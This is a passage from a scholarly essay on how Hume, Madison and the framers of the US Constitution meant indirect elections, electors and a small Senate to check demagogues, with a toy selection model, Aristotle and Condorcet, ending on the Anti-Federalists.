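Choosing in stages has a drawback that Hume does not discuss. Suppose that each of a county's 100 parishes has 100 voters, that two parties compete, and that each representative votes as his parish's majority wishes. A party that wins 51 votes in each of 51 parishes controls the county meeting and picks the senator, even if everyone else opposes it. It needs 2,601 of the county's 10,000 voters, or about 26%. If it does the same in 51 of the 100 counties, it controls the senate with about 13% of the country's voters. Votes would be extremely unlikely to be spread this efficiently, but smaller distortions would be common.

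The same arithmetic can help or hurt a demagogue, depending on where his followers live. If they all live in a few parishes, he wins only those parishes, but if 51% of the voters in every parish support him, his side wins all 10,000 seats. He must also win over his own neighbors, because the county meetings can only choose men whom some parish has already elected. Beyond that, the tiers stop a widely popular man only if the representatives are willing to overrule the voters who elected them.

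Hume argued against the common opinion, held by Montesquieu among others, that a republic could survive only in a small territory. He thought a large republic was harder to found than a small one but easier to keep steady. One reason it was harder to found was that people in distant regions struggle to agree on a free constitution, yet readily unite in "esteem and reverence for a single person," who may then use his popularity to seize power and make himself king.

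Hume meant this as a warning about the founding. He believed that once a large republic existed, the distance between its parts would make it very hard to hurry them into bad measures "by intrigue, prejudice, or passion." But he gives no reason why people would stop revering a single person under a republic, and a war could produce a new hero at any time. His better protection is that the people have no great office to give such a hero. Every year the senate elects the chief magistrate, called the protector, from among its own members, and in wartime an officer with an army in the field cannot hold civil office. Emergency powers last six months, and the protector shares them with a council.

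Hume's plan was read in both Britain and France. Susato (2014), in *Hume as an Ami de la Liberté*, shows that British radicals such as Thomas Paine and Mary Wollstonecraft took it seriously, and that reformers often linked it to the National Assembly of revolutionary France, whose members were also elected indirectly. One of the skeptics Susato cites, the historian John Gillies, noted that France had tried Hume's "deputies of deputies" and that they had done the country no good. One revolutionary assembly is a poor test of Hume's idea, especially since its members all debated together, which Hume had wanted to prevent.

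### Madison's diagnosis

James Madison knew state politics from his own experience as a legislator. In April 1787, a month before the Philadelphia convention, he listed the faults of the American confederation in a memorandum, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. He considered the injustice of state laws the worst fault, because it raised doubts about whether majorities were the safest guardians of the public good and of private rights.

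Madison put part of the blame on representatives. Men seek seats out of ambition, personal interest or concern for the public good, and he thought experience showed the last to be the least common. Candidates who want something for themselves campaign hardest and win most often. Voters may fail to remove them at the next election, because selfish measures are easy to disguise and tricks that worked once often work again. Even an honest representative, if he is poorly informed, may become "the dupe of a favorite leader" who dresses up bad arguments in popular eloquence. This demagogue works inside the legislature, on members already elected, who would need good judgment as well as honesty to resist him.

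Madison thought the people themselves were a "still more fatal" cause. A majority with a common interest or passion can pass whatever laws it likes, and he did not trust prudence, reputation or religion to restrain it. He argued that one person would not be safe if two others with an interest opposed to his rights could outvote him, and he saw no reason why a thousand people would be safer if two thousand others could outvote them. His main remedy was a larger republic, in which a majority with one shared interest would form less easily. As an "auxiliary" remedy he wanted an election process that would extract "the purest and noblest characters" from society, but he did not describe the process.

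### The argument of *Federalist 10*

Seven months later Madison published the argument in a New York newspaper as *The Federalist 10*. Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, calls it by far the most widely read and cited of the *Federalist* essays. Its subject is faction, which Madison defines as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the lasting interests of the community. Attachment to rival leaders is one source of faction, but the most common and durable source is the unequal distribution of property.

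Madison argues that no government can remove the causes of faction, because it would have to either destroy liberty, which would be worse than faction itself, or give everyone the same opinions and interests, which is impossible. It can only control the effects. The majority can vote down a minority faction, but a small democracy in which the citizens govern in person has no defense against a majority faction, because the faction's members are already assembled and can act on their shared passion.

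A republic, which for Madison means government by elected representatives, differs from such a democracy in two ways, the first of which is representation. Passing the public's views through a chosen body may "refine and enlarge" them, because wise and patriotic representatives may see the country's true interest better than the people would if they met for the purpose. Here the representatives refine opinions and laws. Unlike Hume's county meetings, they do not choose other officers, though at the Convention Madison had also spoken in favor of refining appointments by "successive filtrations."

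Madison immediately admits that "the effect may be inverted." Men of factious tempers, local prejudices or "sinister designs" may win votes by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people. Since representation depends on the quality of the representatives, Madison has to show that a large republic will choose better ones than a small republic.

He first argues that an assembly needs enough members to guard against the plots of a few, but not so many that it becomes a confused crowd. Since these limits are much the same everywhere, a large republic has fewer seats for its population. If the proportion of fit people is no lower there, voters will have more fit people to choose from for each seat, and so a better chance of choosing well. Figures from *The Federalist 55*, which scholars usually attribute to Madison, show how large this effect could be. The essay puts the Rhode Island legislature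 at one member or more for every thousand people, while the Constitution would allow the House of Representatives no more than one for every thirty thousand. If one person in a thousand were fit for office, Rhode Island would have at most one such person for each seat, and the House at least thirty.

He then argues that each representative will need votes from more citizens, so unworthy candidates will find it harder to practice the "vicious arts, by which elections are too often carried." Voters, he says, will be more likely to choose men with "the most attractive merit" and well-established reputations. He is probably right about bribery and private favors, which cost more as the number of voters grows. His argument is much less convincing for speeches, pamphlets, and newspaper essays like his own, which can reach thousands of people for little more than the cost of reaching hundreds.

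Hume's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Britain and Ireland had nine or ten million people in his day, so one of his parishes would have had about a thousand inhabitants, and he trusted voters at that scale because they would know the candidates. In a district of thirty thousand, most voters would be judging a stranger by his reputation, which Hume thought they did badly. Madison concedes that in a very large district the representative will know too little about local conditions, and answers that the states will look after local matters. But that answer doesn't address Hume's concern, which was how well the voters know the representative.

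The other difference between a republic and a small democracy is size, and Madison relies on it most. A large republic contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. If it does share one, its members will have trouble discovering their strength and acting together. People who know that their purpose is dishonorable also trust one another less as more of them have to cooperate. Madison concludes that "factious leaders may kindle a flame" in their own states but will not be able to spread it through the others.

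This works well against a leader who speaks for one interest, such as debtors who want paper money. It works less well against the man Hume warned about, whom people in every region revere for who he is, because his followers need no other interest in common. Madison's readers knew of such a man, George Washington. He had given up his command at the end of the war, but the size of the country had not prevented his popularity.

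### Orators in large assemblies

*Federalist 10* briefly states, as a premise, that an assembly's size must be limited. Publius returned to the subject in February 1788 to answer critics who complained that a House of 65 members was too small to trust. He argued that sixty or seventy men may be more safely trusted with a given power than six or seven, but that six or seven hundred would not be safer still. Even if every citizen of Athens had been a Socrates, he wrote, "every Athenian assembly would still have been a mob," because passion always defeats reason in a very large assembly, whoever its members are.

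If an assembly of philosophers would still be a mob, no filter for choosing better members will protect a large chamber from a demagogue. The chamber's size and rules will matter more than the quality of its members. Publius still thought that quality mattered, and he ends the essay by saying that republican government presupposes more virtue in people than any other form does.

A week later *The Federalist 58* took up the same point. Madison and Hamilton both claimed this essay, but scholars generally attribute it to Madison. He argues that the more members an assembly has, the fewer actually direct it, because passion overpowers reason more as numbers rise and because a larger assembly contains a higher proportion of poorly informed and weak members, who are most easily swayed by the eloquence of a few. He says that in the ancient republics, where all the people met in person, a single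 orator usually ruled as completely as if he had held a scepter. He concludes that people who keep adding representatives to prevent government by a few get the opposite. The government will look more democratic, "but the soul that animates it will be more oligarchic."

Madison gives no examples to support this. The condemnation of the Athenian generals in 406 BCE fits his description, since a shouting crowd frightened the objectors into silence. But Athens more often had several leading orators at once, who attacked one another in the assembly and prosecuted one another in the courts. His second reason also depends on how voters fill the extra seats. If a larger House means smaller districts, and Hume was right that people judge their neighbors well, the added members need not be weaker than the rest.

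### How much Madison owed to Hume

*Federalist 10* does not name Hume, but many scholars have seen his influence in it. In a 1957 essay, the historian Douglass Adair argued that Madison took the idea of the large republic from "Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth." Madison's argument closely resembles Hume's. Hume says that distance makes it hard for intrigue or passion to hurry the parts of a large state into bad measures, and Madison says in "Vices" that people in a large society have "less opportunity of communication and concert." The remark about Socrates also resembles the line that Hume took from Retz, including the qualification that it makes no difference who the members are. In 1788 Jonathan Jackson, a former member of the Continental Congress whom Susato quotes, also argued that well-organized large countries could be better governed democratically than small ones, and he named Hume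 as his one great authority.

Later scholars have extended and attacked Adair's case. Mark Spencer added Hume's *History of England* as a source for Madison's views on the causes of faction. Zubia (2026), in *Beyond Hume*, accepts that Madison learned from Hume about faction but calls the usual picture of a Humean Madison misleading, and says there is no basis for Adair's image of him writing with Hume's *Essays* open on the desk. Zubia emphasizes instead John Witherspoon, Madison's teacher at Princeton, who put Hume on a reading list but mentioned him in lectures mainly to refute him. Witherspoon taught that reason and conscience can govern the passions. Zubia concludes that Madison relied above all on wise and disinterested representatives, and only secondarily on the clash of factions.

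Zubia's best evidence is a passage from *The Federalist 57*, which says that a constitution should first obtain rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. But in "Vices" Madison calls the choice of noble characters the auxiliary remedy, and in *Federalist 10* he says it is "principally" the greater number of citizens and extent of territory that make faction less dangerous. He also warns there that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." He probably wanted both wise, virtuous rulers and a large republic, and gave each more weight when it suited his argument. In the two texts that deal most directly with faction, he relied more on the republic's size.

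Focusing on Hume's influence on Madison can also obscure how much their plans differ. Hume would divide the people into small bodies, have each level elect the one above it, and tie senators to their electors through annual elections. Madison would have large districts elect the House directly for two years, and he counted on the variety of interests in the country to prevent a majority from forming.

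### A toy model of selection

Madison's argument about numbers assumes that voters will probably choose better when they have a larger number of fit candidates to choose from. A toy arithmetic model, which uses nothing from real elections, can show how far this holds.

In this model, every candidate has a competence score and a persuasiveness score, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chooser, either a voter or a committee, cannot see the scores separately and picks the candidate with the highest total of competence plus *k* times persuasiveness. A perfect judge of competence would have *k* = 0, while a chooser with *k* = 2 gives persuasiveness twice the weight of competence.

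The candidates' totals have a standard deviation of √(1 + *k*²). If *m* is the expected highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's expected competence is *m*/√(1 + *k*²), and the winner's expected persuasiveness is *k* times that. For 10 candidates *m* is about 1.54, and for 100 it is about 2.51.

| Weight on persuasiveness (*k*) | Candidates | Winner's expected competence | Winner's expected persuasiveness |
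|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.24 | 1.12 |

Madison is right that a larger pool helps, since even a poor judge picks a more competent winner from 100 candidates than from 10. But the winner's persuasiveness rises twice as much as their competence, so when the choice is a bad one, the larger pool also produces a more formidable demagogue.

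Here, a better chooser raises the winner's expected competence more than a larger pool of candidates does. Cutting *k* from 2 to 0.5 doubles it whatever the number of candidates, while multiplying the candidates by ten raises it by only about 63%. A chooser with *k* = 2 would need roughly 570 candidates to do as well as a chooser with *k* = 0.5 does with 10. With 10 candidates, cutting *k* from 2 to 0.5 also reduces the chance that the winner is less competent than the average candidate from about 23% to about 2%.

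The model also roughly quantifies the disagreement between Hume and Madison about distance. Suppose that neighbors choosing among 10 candidates have a *k* of 0.5, and that a larger district offers 100 candidates whom the voters know less well. The larger district gets the more competent winner only if its *k* stays below about 1.5. Neither man could measure this, and each assumed the answer that suited his plan.

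Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Persuasiveness may be part of governing well, as Gorgias claimed when he pointed to the walls and docks of Athens. Candidates are also not a random sample, and if Madison was right that self-interested men campaign hardest, enlarging the pool may add mostly such men. The model also has no score for intentions, so a perfect judge of competence could still choose an able man who meant to overthrow the constitution. Dionysius of Syracuse, who had himself elected general and then ruled for nearly forty years, might well have ranked first on competence.

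## How the framers designed the election of presidents and senators

On May 31, 1787, the delegates at Philadelphia debated who should elect the lower house of the new national legislature. Madison's notes are the fullest record of the arguments. Teaching American History's *Thursday, May 31* reprints his notes for that day, in which Roger Sherman of Connecticut opposed election by the people because they lacked information and were "constantly liable to be misled." Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts thought the people had enough virtue but were "the dupes of pretended patriots." He said that scheming men in his state spread false reports that nobody on the spot could refute. Gerry was describing demagogues, though he didn't use the word. But one of his examples was the popular demand for lower official salaries, which taxpayers could have supported without being misled.

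George Mason of Virginia agreed that the states had been too democratic, but he feared the opposite extreme. He reminded the delegates that their descendants would soon be scattered through the lowest classes. James Wilson of Pennsylvania wanted to raise the "federal pyramid" high, and so he wanted to give it a broad base.

Madison argued that the people had to elect at least one branch directly. Otherwise the state legislatures might elect the lower house, the lower house the upper, and the two together the executive, until "the people would be lost sight of altogether." He favored refining popular appointments by "successive filtrations" but thought the policy could go too far, and he wanted it only for the upper house, the executive and the judges. *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787* also records a remark missing from Madison's own notes, that there would be "no danger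 of Demagogues" if the people voted in large districts. Madison was thus relying on large districts to protect the lower house and on indirect selection to protect the other offices. The Convention, voting by state, approved popular election of the lower house by six to two, with two delegations evenly split.

### Congress, the people or electors

The delegates had far more difficulty deciding how to choose the president. Slonim (1986), in *The Electoral College at Philadelphia*, counts twenty-one days of discussion and more than thirty votes on the question. They began with election by the national legislature, because most state legislatures chose their governors. But a president who wanted a second term would have to please the legislators, so the delegates limited him to one term of seven years. That limit meant he could not be rewarded with re-election for governing well. Each time the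 delegates changed the length of the term or the rule on re-election, they had to reconsider who should elect the president.

Wilson proposed electors as early as June 2. Voters in special districts would choose the electors, who would then meet and elect an executive from outside their group. In Madison's notes for *Saturday, June 2*, Wilson wants to keep the state governments out of the election and thinks the people would have more confidence in such an executive than in one chosen by the legislature. He does not present electors as a way to shield the office from the people. Gerry doubted that people in large districts knew enough even to choose electors. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina saw no advantage in electors over state legislators, whom the people also elected. The motion lost by eight states to two.

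On July 17 Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania moved to let the citizens elect the president. He said they would always prefer a man of "continental reputation," while legislators would choose by intrigue, like cardinals electing a pope. (Hume had used the papal conclave as a model for his senate.) Charles Pinckney of South Carolina replied that a few "active & designing men" would lead the people. Morris answered that this might happen in a small district but never across the whole continent.

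Mason then said that asking the people to choose a president was as unnatural as referring "a trial of colours to a blind man." Historians often quote this as proof that the framers distrusted democracy. Slonim disagrees, arguing that Mason questioned the people's ability to choose, not their right. Mason's reason, recorded in *Madison's Notes on the Constitutional Convention, July 17*, supports Slonim. He said the country was so large that the people could not know enough to compare the candidates. But his comparison is harsher than his reason, because it implies that voters could never learn enough to choose. Morris's motion lost by nine states to one.

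Two days later the delegates changed course. According to Madison's *The Journal of the Debates in the Convention which Framed the Constitution* (1908), Morris warned that a president whom the legislature could appoint and impeach would become the tool of "some leading demagogue in the Legislature." Madison had described the same kind of demagogue in "Vices." The Convention voted for electors by six states to three, with Massachusetts divided. It reversed that decision on July 24 after delegates objected that able men would not travel so far to cast one vote. Williamson predicted, in Madison's entry for *Tuesday, July 24*, that the electors would not be men of the first or even the second rank, because such men would prefer a seat in Congress. Wilson, wanting to avoid election by the whole legislature, suggested drawing up to fifteen of its members by lot and having them choose the president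 at once. Gerry thought this left too much to chance and admitted that the delegates seemed "entirely at a loss."

In his entry for *Wednesday, July 25*, Madison considers each possible way to choose the president. He argues that if Congress chose, the election would divide it, candidates would bargain with its strongest faction, and foreign ministers would interfere, as they had in Germany and Poland. He objects to the state legislatures because they had a record of harmful measures, which the new government was supposed to control, and to the governors because candidates and foreign agents would know who they were and could court them in advance. Electors chosen by the people for the occasion, who met and voted immediately, would leave little time for such plots. But the Convention had just rejected electors, and Madison says he likes direct election by the people best, "with all its imperfections."

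Madison saw two difficulties with electing the president by popular vote. People would favor candidates from their own state, which would hurt the small states, and the North had more qualified voters than the South. He said that, as a southerner, he was willing to make the sacrifice. His position is surprising because in May he had listed the executive among the offices that should be filled through intermediaries rather than directly by the people. He may have come to think that a nationwide electorate was enough protection, as he had said of large districts.

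Gerry answered that the people's ignorance would let any group with members throughout the Union deceive them into any appointment. He said such a group already existed in the Order of the Cincinnati, a society of former army officers. His argument also applies to Madison's later defense of the large republic in *Federalist 10*, because the distance that makes it hard for scattered voters to act together gives an advantage to the few who are already organized.

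Williamson made the most useful suggestion of the day, that each voter name three candidates, so that some votes would go to men from other states. Morris proposed two instead, at least one of them from outside the voter's state. The Convention refused by six states to five even to consider the idea, and the next day it returned to election by Congress.

### The September compromise

In late August the delegates still had not settled how to choose the president. Madison's entry for *Friday, August 24*, shows that direct election lost by nine states to two and popularly chosen electors by six to five. A vote on the principle of electors alone tied at four to four. The small states also resented a decision to have the two houses of Congress vote together for president, since the large states would dominate a joint ballot. A week later the delegates gave the problem to a committee with one member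 from each state. Colonial Williamsburg's *Why Does the United States Have an Electoral College* credits John Dickinson of Delaware with turning the committee toward electors. He feared that the people might not ratify a Constitution that gave them no part in choosing the president.

Madison's entry for *Tuesday, September 4*, records the reasons Morris gave for the committee's plan. Most concerned Congress, and he did not mention demagogues or the ignorance of voters. He said that election by Congress invited intrigue and faction, required a ban on re-election, and would leave the Senate trying a president it had helped to choose. Nobody had seemed satisfied with it, he said, and many delegates even wanted the people to choose directly. Above all, he argued, the president had to be independent of the legislature. He added that electors voting at the same time and far apart would avoid "the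 great evil of cabal," meaning secret deals over the appointment.

Pinckney objected that the electors would be strangers to the candidates and so unable to compare them. If he was right, the plan had only moved Mason's information problem from the voters to the electors. Mason thought the plan had removed the danger of cabal, but he predicted that the electors would fail to agree "nineteen times in twenty," which under the committee's plan would leave the choice to the Senate. Wilson objected strongly to this because the Senate would also share in appointments and treaties and try impeachments. On September 6 Sherman proposed giving the final choice to the House of Representatives, with one vote for each state. This kept the small states' advantage without adding to the Senate's power, and it passed by ten states to one.

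### How the original system worked

Under the amended plan in Madison's entry for *Thursday, September 6*, each state appointed as many electors as it had senators and representatives, "in such manner as its Legislature may direct." The legislature could therefore hold a popular election or appoint the electors itself. No member of Congress or federal officeholder could be an elector.

The electors met in their own states, all on the same day. Each voted by ballot for two people, at least one of whom had to live in another state, and did not say which of the two he wanted as president. Each state's electors then sent a sealed list of the votes to the president of the Senate, who opened the lists before both houses so the votes could be counted.

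To win, a candidate needed votes from a majority of the electors. With all thirteen states taking part, there would be 91 electors, each casting two votes, and a candidate would need 46 votes for a majority. Up to three candidates could reach that number, in which case the one with the most votes became president. If two candidates had majorities and tied, the House chose between them. If nobody had a majority, the House chose from the five highest. Each state delegation in the House had one vote, and the winner needed a majority of all the states. The runner-up became vice president.

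Besides protecting small states, the outsider rule favored candidates whom few people strongly opposed. Suppose that 50 of the 91 electors love one leader, the other 41 hate him, and 80 of the 91 would accept a second man as one of their two choices. If everyone votes sincerely, the second man wins by 80 votes to 50, even though a majority prefers the first. Such a system should hurt a leader who rises by attacking the people's supposed enemies.

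But it depends on sincere voting. The leader's 50 electors could waste their second votes on obscure men from other states, leaving the rival with at most 41. Madison had noticed this danger in July, though he doubted that electors in many states would be confident enough to try it. Slonim thinks the need for a majority discouraged wasted votes, since it was possible that no candidate would reach one. That would deter electors who were unsure of their favorite's strength, but not the 50 in this example, who already have a majority. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts also pointed out that a very obscure man with very few votes might become vice president.

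### The dangers named in *Federalist 68*

Hamilton, writing as Publius, defended the plan in *The Federalist 68* in March 1788 and called it excellent, if not perfect. The table matches the dangers he named with the rules meant to prevent them.

| Danger | Rule | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tumult and disorder | Several electors in each state, meeting separately | Choosing electors excites people less than choosing a president, and passions in one meeting do not spread to the next |
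| Cabal and intrigue | Electors who serve once and vote on the same day | Plotters have little time to combine across thirteen states |
| Presidential influence | No members of Congress or federal officeholders as electors | The president has fewer favors to trade for votes |
| Foreign influence | No standing body makes the first choice | Foreign powers do not know in advance whom to corrupt |
| "Little arts of popularity" | A majority of electors from the whole Union | Tricks that win a single state are not enough |

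Keeping the electors apart made plotting harder, but it also limited the information they could share. Hamilton wanted electors to weigh the candidates carefully, yet an elector in Georgia could not tell one in New Hampshire what he knew about a candidate from Georgia. Richard Spaight of North Carolina wanted the electors to meet in one place and make the final choice there, but only his own state supported him.

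The protection against foreign influence was also weaker if the election went to the House, a standing body whose members any ambassador could identify. Wilson answered that Congress would choose from a short list as soon as the votes were known, leaving little time for bribery. He also expected more men to become nationally known as the states grew closer, which would help the electors agree.

Hamilton's argument most relevant to demagogues is that "low intrigue" and the "little arts of popularity" may be enough to win the highest office in one state, but winning the confidence of the whole Union takes "a different kind of merit." He considered it a "moral certainty" that the presidency would never go to a man who was not exceptionally well qualified.

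This argument depends more on the size of the country than on the electors. Morris had used almost the same argument in July in favor of direct election, saying that "momentary lies" often decided small elections but could not decide a national one. Neither he nor Hamilton explained what would stop the nationally revered leader Hume had feared. Against such a leader, Hamilton had to rely on the electors' judgment, and he simply asserted that a small number of people selected by their fellow citizens would probably have the necessary information and discernment. Apart from the ban on officeholders, the Constitution set no qualifications for electors.

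Contingent Magazine's *The Electoral Punt* (2020) cautions against treating Hamilton's essay as a record of the framers' original intent. Hamilton had wanted a president who served for life, and he was defending a plan that others had made. He also wrote that the people of each state would choose the electors, although the Constitution let the state legislatures choose them. His essay is good evidence of what a supporter expected to persuade the public, but much weaker evidence of why the Convention voted as it did.

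### The Senate

In the debate of May 31, Edmund Randolph of Virginia blamed the country's troubles on "the turbulence and follies of democracy" and called for a senate small enough to avoid the passions of large assemblies. He proposed that the lower house elect the senators from candidates nominated by the state legislatures, but the Convention rejected this by seven states to three. Rufus King pointed out that if the legislatures elected the senators directly and seats were proportional to population, the Senate would need eighty or a hundred members before Delaware was entitled to one. In June the Convention gave the state legislatures the power to elect senators, and in July it gave the states equal representation as a concession to the small states. This also produced the small chamber Randolph wanted, since the new Senate would have only 26 members.

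Senators served for six years, with a third of the seats up for election every two years. They had to be at least thirty years old and to have been citizens for nine years, compared with twenty-five and seven for members of the House. *The Federalist 62* (1788), which scholars usually attribute to Madison, says that senators needed more knowledge and a more stable character, which age would help to supply. It defends election by the state legislatures because this favored a "select appointment" and gave the states a part in the national government. It also warns that large single assemblies are easily "seduced by factious leaders," and argues that a body meant to correct this fault should be small, with members who serve long enough to be firm.

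*The Federalist 63*, also from 1788, warns that the people may at times be misled by "the artful misrepresentations of interested men" into demanding measures they will later regret. A respected senate could delay such measures until the people had calmed down. Long terms would give senators a chance to be proved right before they faced re-election. Staggered elections would also slow a popular leader. Even if his allies won every seat in one election, they would gain only a third of the Senate, and he would have to stay popular for another two years to win a majority.

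Maryland already had a senate of this kind. According to Slonim, the voters chose electors, who then chose fifteen senators for five-year terms. James Bowdoin, a former governor of Massachusetts, thought the plan for presidential electors probably came from Maryland. In *Federalist 63*, Madison used Maryland to answer critics who feared that the federal Senate would become a tyrannical aristocracy. Maryland's senate was even further from popular control, because it filled its own vacancies, yet it had shown no sign of becoming one, and its reputation had grown.

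Maryland's experience was reasonable evidence on the point at issue, though it came from one state and little more than ten years. It did not show that the electors had chosen better men than the voters would have. Maryland was also not a close model for electing federal senators, because its electors served only for the occasion, like the presidential electors, while the state legislatures that would choose federal senators were standing bodies. Madison had refused to trust the state legislatures to choose the president because of their harmful measures, and Hamilton said that standing bodies could be "tampered with" beforehand. Both objections still apply when the same legislators choose a senator. The framers probably accepted the inconsistency because they needed the states' support.

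John Jay wrote *The Federalist 64* (1788) about treaties, which the president would make with the Senate's consent. He argued that the presidential electors and the state legislatures would generally consist of the "most enlightened and respectable" citizens and would choose people known for ability and virtue. In popular elections, he thought, party zeal took advantage of ignorance, hope and fear. He also praised the minimum ages of thirty-five for presidents and thirty for senators because they limited the choice to men the people had had time to judge. This protected the electors from "brilliant appearances of genius and patriotism" that could mislead as well as dazzle.

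Jay argued by analogy that since wise kings have able ministers, electors would also choose well, because they would know more about the candidates than a king could. He gave no examples of select assemblies choosing better than voters. His point about age is more convincing, but an age limit would work just as well in a direct election. It would have excluded Dionysius of Syracuse, who was about twenty-five when he took power, but not a patient man like Herodotus's Deioces.

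### Why the framers chose electors

Ceaser (1979), in *Presidential Selection*, argues that the fear of demagogues was central to the design. He defines demagoguery as stirring up a divisive issue, usually by appealing to a deeply felt prejudice such as racial or class hatred, according to the University of Richmond's summary of his argument, *Presidential Selection, ch. 1 (Ceaser)* (2020). Ceaser thinks the framers hoped to discourage demagogues before an election even took place. If popular appeals were unlikely to win the presidency, ambitious men would try to build a long record of public service instead.

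This fits Hamilton's essay well but the Convention less well. Wilson, Morris and Madison, who did much to bring about the final plan, all said they preferred direct election or something close to it. Gerry, who warned most often about designing men, refused to sign the Constitution. Ceaser also suggests that the framers came to distrust popular authority in general because they found it hard to tell demagoguery from acceptable appeals to the people. That may be true of Gerry and Sherman but is hard to reconcile with Morris's confidence that the people would choose well.

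The historian Alexander Keyssar gives more weight to poor information. In an interview for the Ash Center's *Democracy Paradox*, he points out how slowly news traveled and says the framers expected electors to know more about the candidates than ordinary voters did. He thinks the states' restrictions on who could vote were the main protection against "the rabble." Poor information explains Mason's position better than a general distrust of democracy does, and it also explains why several delegates expected the system to work better as communication improved.

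The number of electors for each state followed the compromises that had already settled representation in Congress. Virginia would have 12 electors and Delaware 3, a ratio of four to one, although the census of 1790 found nearly twelve times as many people in Virginia. Small states also had an equal vote if the election went to the House, and they fought to keep this second chance. The Convention rejected Madison's motion to let a candidate win with votes from only a third of the electors, which would have sent fewer elections to Congress (Oxford University Press, 2016).

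The compromise over Congress also counted three-fifths of a state's slaves toward its seats in the House. Akhil Reed Amar, a law professor at Yale, argues in Time's *The Real Reason the Electoral College Exists* (2021) that electors let the South carry this advantage into presidential elections. The best evidence is that Madison said on July 19 that the South would have no influence "on the score of the Negroes" in a direct election, and that electors would remove the difficulty. Williamson had made a similar point about Virginia two days earlier.

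The historian Sean Wilentz defends the opposite view in History News Network's *The Electoral College and the Myth of a Proslavery Ploy*. The Convention's votes give him some support. Only North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia voted against electors when the Convention first approved them, and the two Carolinas voted no again in September. Outside the Beltway's *No, the Electoral College Wasn’t About Slavery* quotes an argument that the three-fifths advantage was incidental, since the slave states would also have had it if Congress had chosen the president. In July, Pierce Butler of South Carolina asked for every state to have an equal number of electoral votes, which would have removed the three-fifths advantage from presidential elections.

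These votes show that the most committed slave states did not push for electors, but they are weaker evidence of why direct election failed. On July 17 the five states from Maryland southward all voted against it. If they had supported it, it would have passed by six states to four. If the other four opposing states had switched instead, it would have failed on a tie. Southern opposition was therefore enough to defeat direct election, and slavery was probably an important reason for that opposition, although some southern delegates, like Mason, gave other reasons. Amar (2021) mentions in *Actually, the Electoral College Was a Pro-Slavery Ploy* that Andrew Jackson later proposed abolishing the electors while keeping each state's share of the vote. Slavery can therefore help explain how the framers divided the votes among the states without explaining why they wanted electors to use their own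 judgment.

Some scholars doubt that there was much of a design. The political scientist John Roche, whom Slonim quotes, called the Electoral College a "jerry-rigged improvisation" that allowed tired delegates to finish their work. Slonim answers that people at the time admired it. He cites a report that Abraham Baldwin of Georgia, a member of the committee that devised it, said the delegates came to see it as the most pleasing feature of the Constitution. But Baldwin was praising his own committee's work after the fact, and the delegates could have liked the system even if it was a hurried compromise.

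Rakove (2022), in *Beyond Sisyphus*, refines Roche's view, arguing that electors won because the delegates saw fatal objections to election by Congress and by the people, not because they saw great merit in electors. This fits the debates best. It explains why the delegates kept returning to election by Congress, and it allows that different delegates rejected direct election for different reasons, including slavery, the small states and poor information. Fear of demagogues was another reason, which Hamilton made more prominent when he defended the result. Rakove adds that the framers lacked "either the time or the imagination" to say who the electors should be. They left that to the state legislatures, which soon had partisan reasons for deciding whom to appoint and how.

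## The case against relying on filters

Filters such as electors, select senates and large districts help only if they usually put better people in office, and two groups of critics doubted that they would. One held that ordinary citizens judge at least as well as select bodies, and that filters mainly favor the rich. The other trusted no method of selection and wanted to limit what anyone in office could do. A person could hold both views and still see some use in filters. Madison, who had called for "successive filtrations," also wrote the best-known defense of limits.

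### Aristotle on the judgment of the many

Aristotle sympathized with the notables, but in Book III of the *Politics* he gave the democratic view one of its best arguments. He says that ordinary people together may judge better than a few good men, just as a feast that many contribute to can be better than a dinner one man pays for. Each person has some share of virtue and good sense, and when they meet they become like one man with many feet, hands and senses. They judge music and poetry well because some understand one part and some another.

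Aristotle then considers the objection that the many should neither elect magistrates nor examine their conduct, since doctors should answer to doctors and people who know geometry will choose the best geometer. He replies that unless the people are "utterly degraded," they may judge as well as experts or better as a body, even though each judges worse alone. He adds that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, as a pilot does a rudder better than the carpenter and a guest a feast better than the cook.

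This argument from use supports audits better than it supports elections. A householder learns whether the roof leaks by living under it, but people voting for a new candidate have not yet lived under his government. The argument also assumes that users can notice the harm. In the *Gorgias*, Plato has Socrates say that if a doctor and a pastry cook competed before an audience of children, the doctor would starve. Guests know at once whether food tastes good, but they may not learn for years whether it was healthy. Similarly, a demagogue who empties the treasury to pay his followers could please them for a long time before they notice the damage.

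The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when larger groups make better decisions. Suppose that each of 1,001 voters decides independently and has a 55% chance of picking the better of two candidates. The majority will pick the better candidate more than 99.9% of the time, while a committee of 11 experts, each with a 70% chance of being right, will do so about 92% of the time. But if 100 of the voters follow an orator who backs the worse candidate, the better candidate's chance of winning falls to about 37%, and if 200 follow him, it falls almost to zero. If two of the 11 experts follow him, the committee still chooses correctly about 73% of the time.

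Condorcet's result covers only part of Aristotle's argument, because Aristotle was thinking of people who pool different kinds of knowledge, not of counting votes. But the result does show why demagogues are a special problem for his argument. A crowd of mediocre judges does well because its members make different mistakes, and a successful orator gets many of them to make the same one. The committee in the example resists better only because its members are assumed to be better judges, which is the point in dispute.

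Aristotle says the argument for the collective judgment of the many cannot hold for every group of people, since it would then apply equally to animals. He thought it dangerous to let the poor hold the great offices, because folly would lead them into error and dishonesty into crime. But he also thought it dangerous to shut them out, because a state that excludes many poor men from office "will necessarily be full of enemies." His solution was Solon's, which let the people elect and audit magistrates but not hold office singly. A filter that keeps the poor out of power may give the next demagogue his followers.

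### Large districts and the "natural aristocracy"

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution in 1787 and 1788, argued that it would hand the government to the rich and well known. Not all of them accepted the name, and Melancton Smith, a leading opponent at New York's ratifying convention, suggested that the two sides exchange names (Historical Society of the New York Courts, 2026). Two New York essayists, writing as "Brutus" and "the Federal Farmer", made many of the same arguments as Smith. Some scholars think that Smith or his friends wrote those essays too, so these may not be independent opinions.

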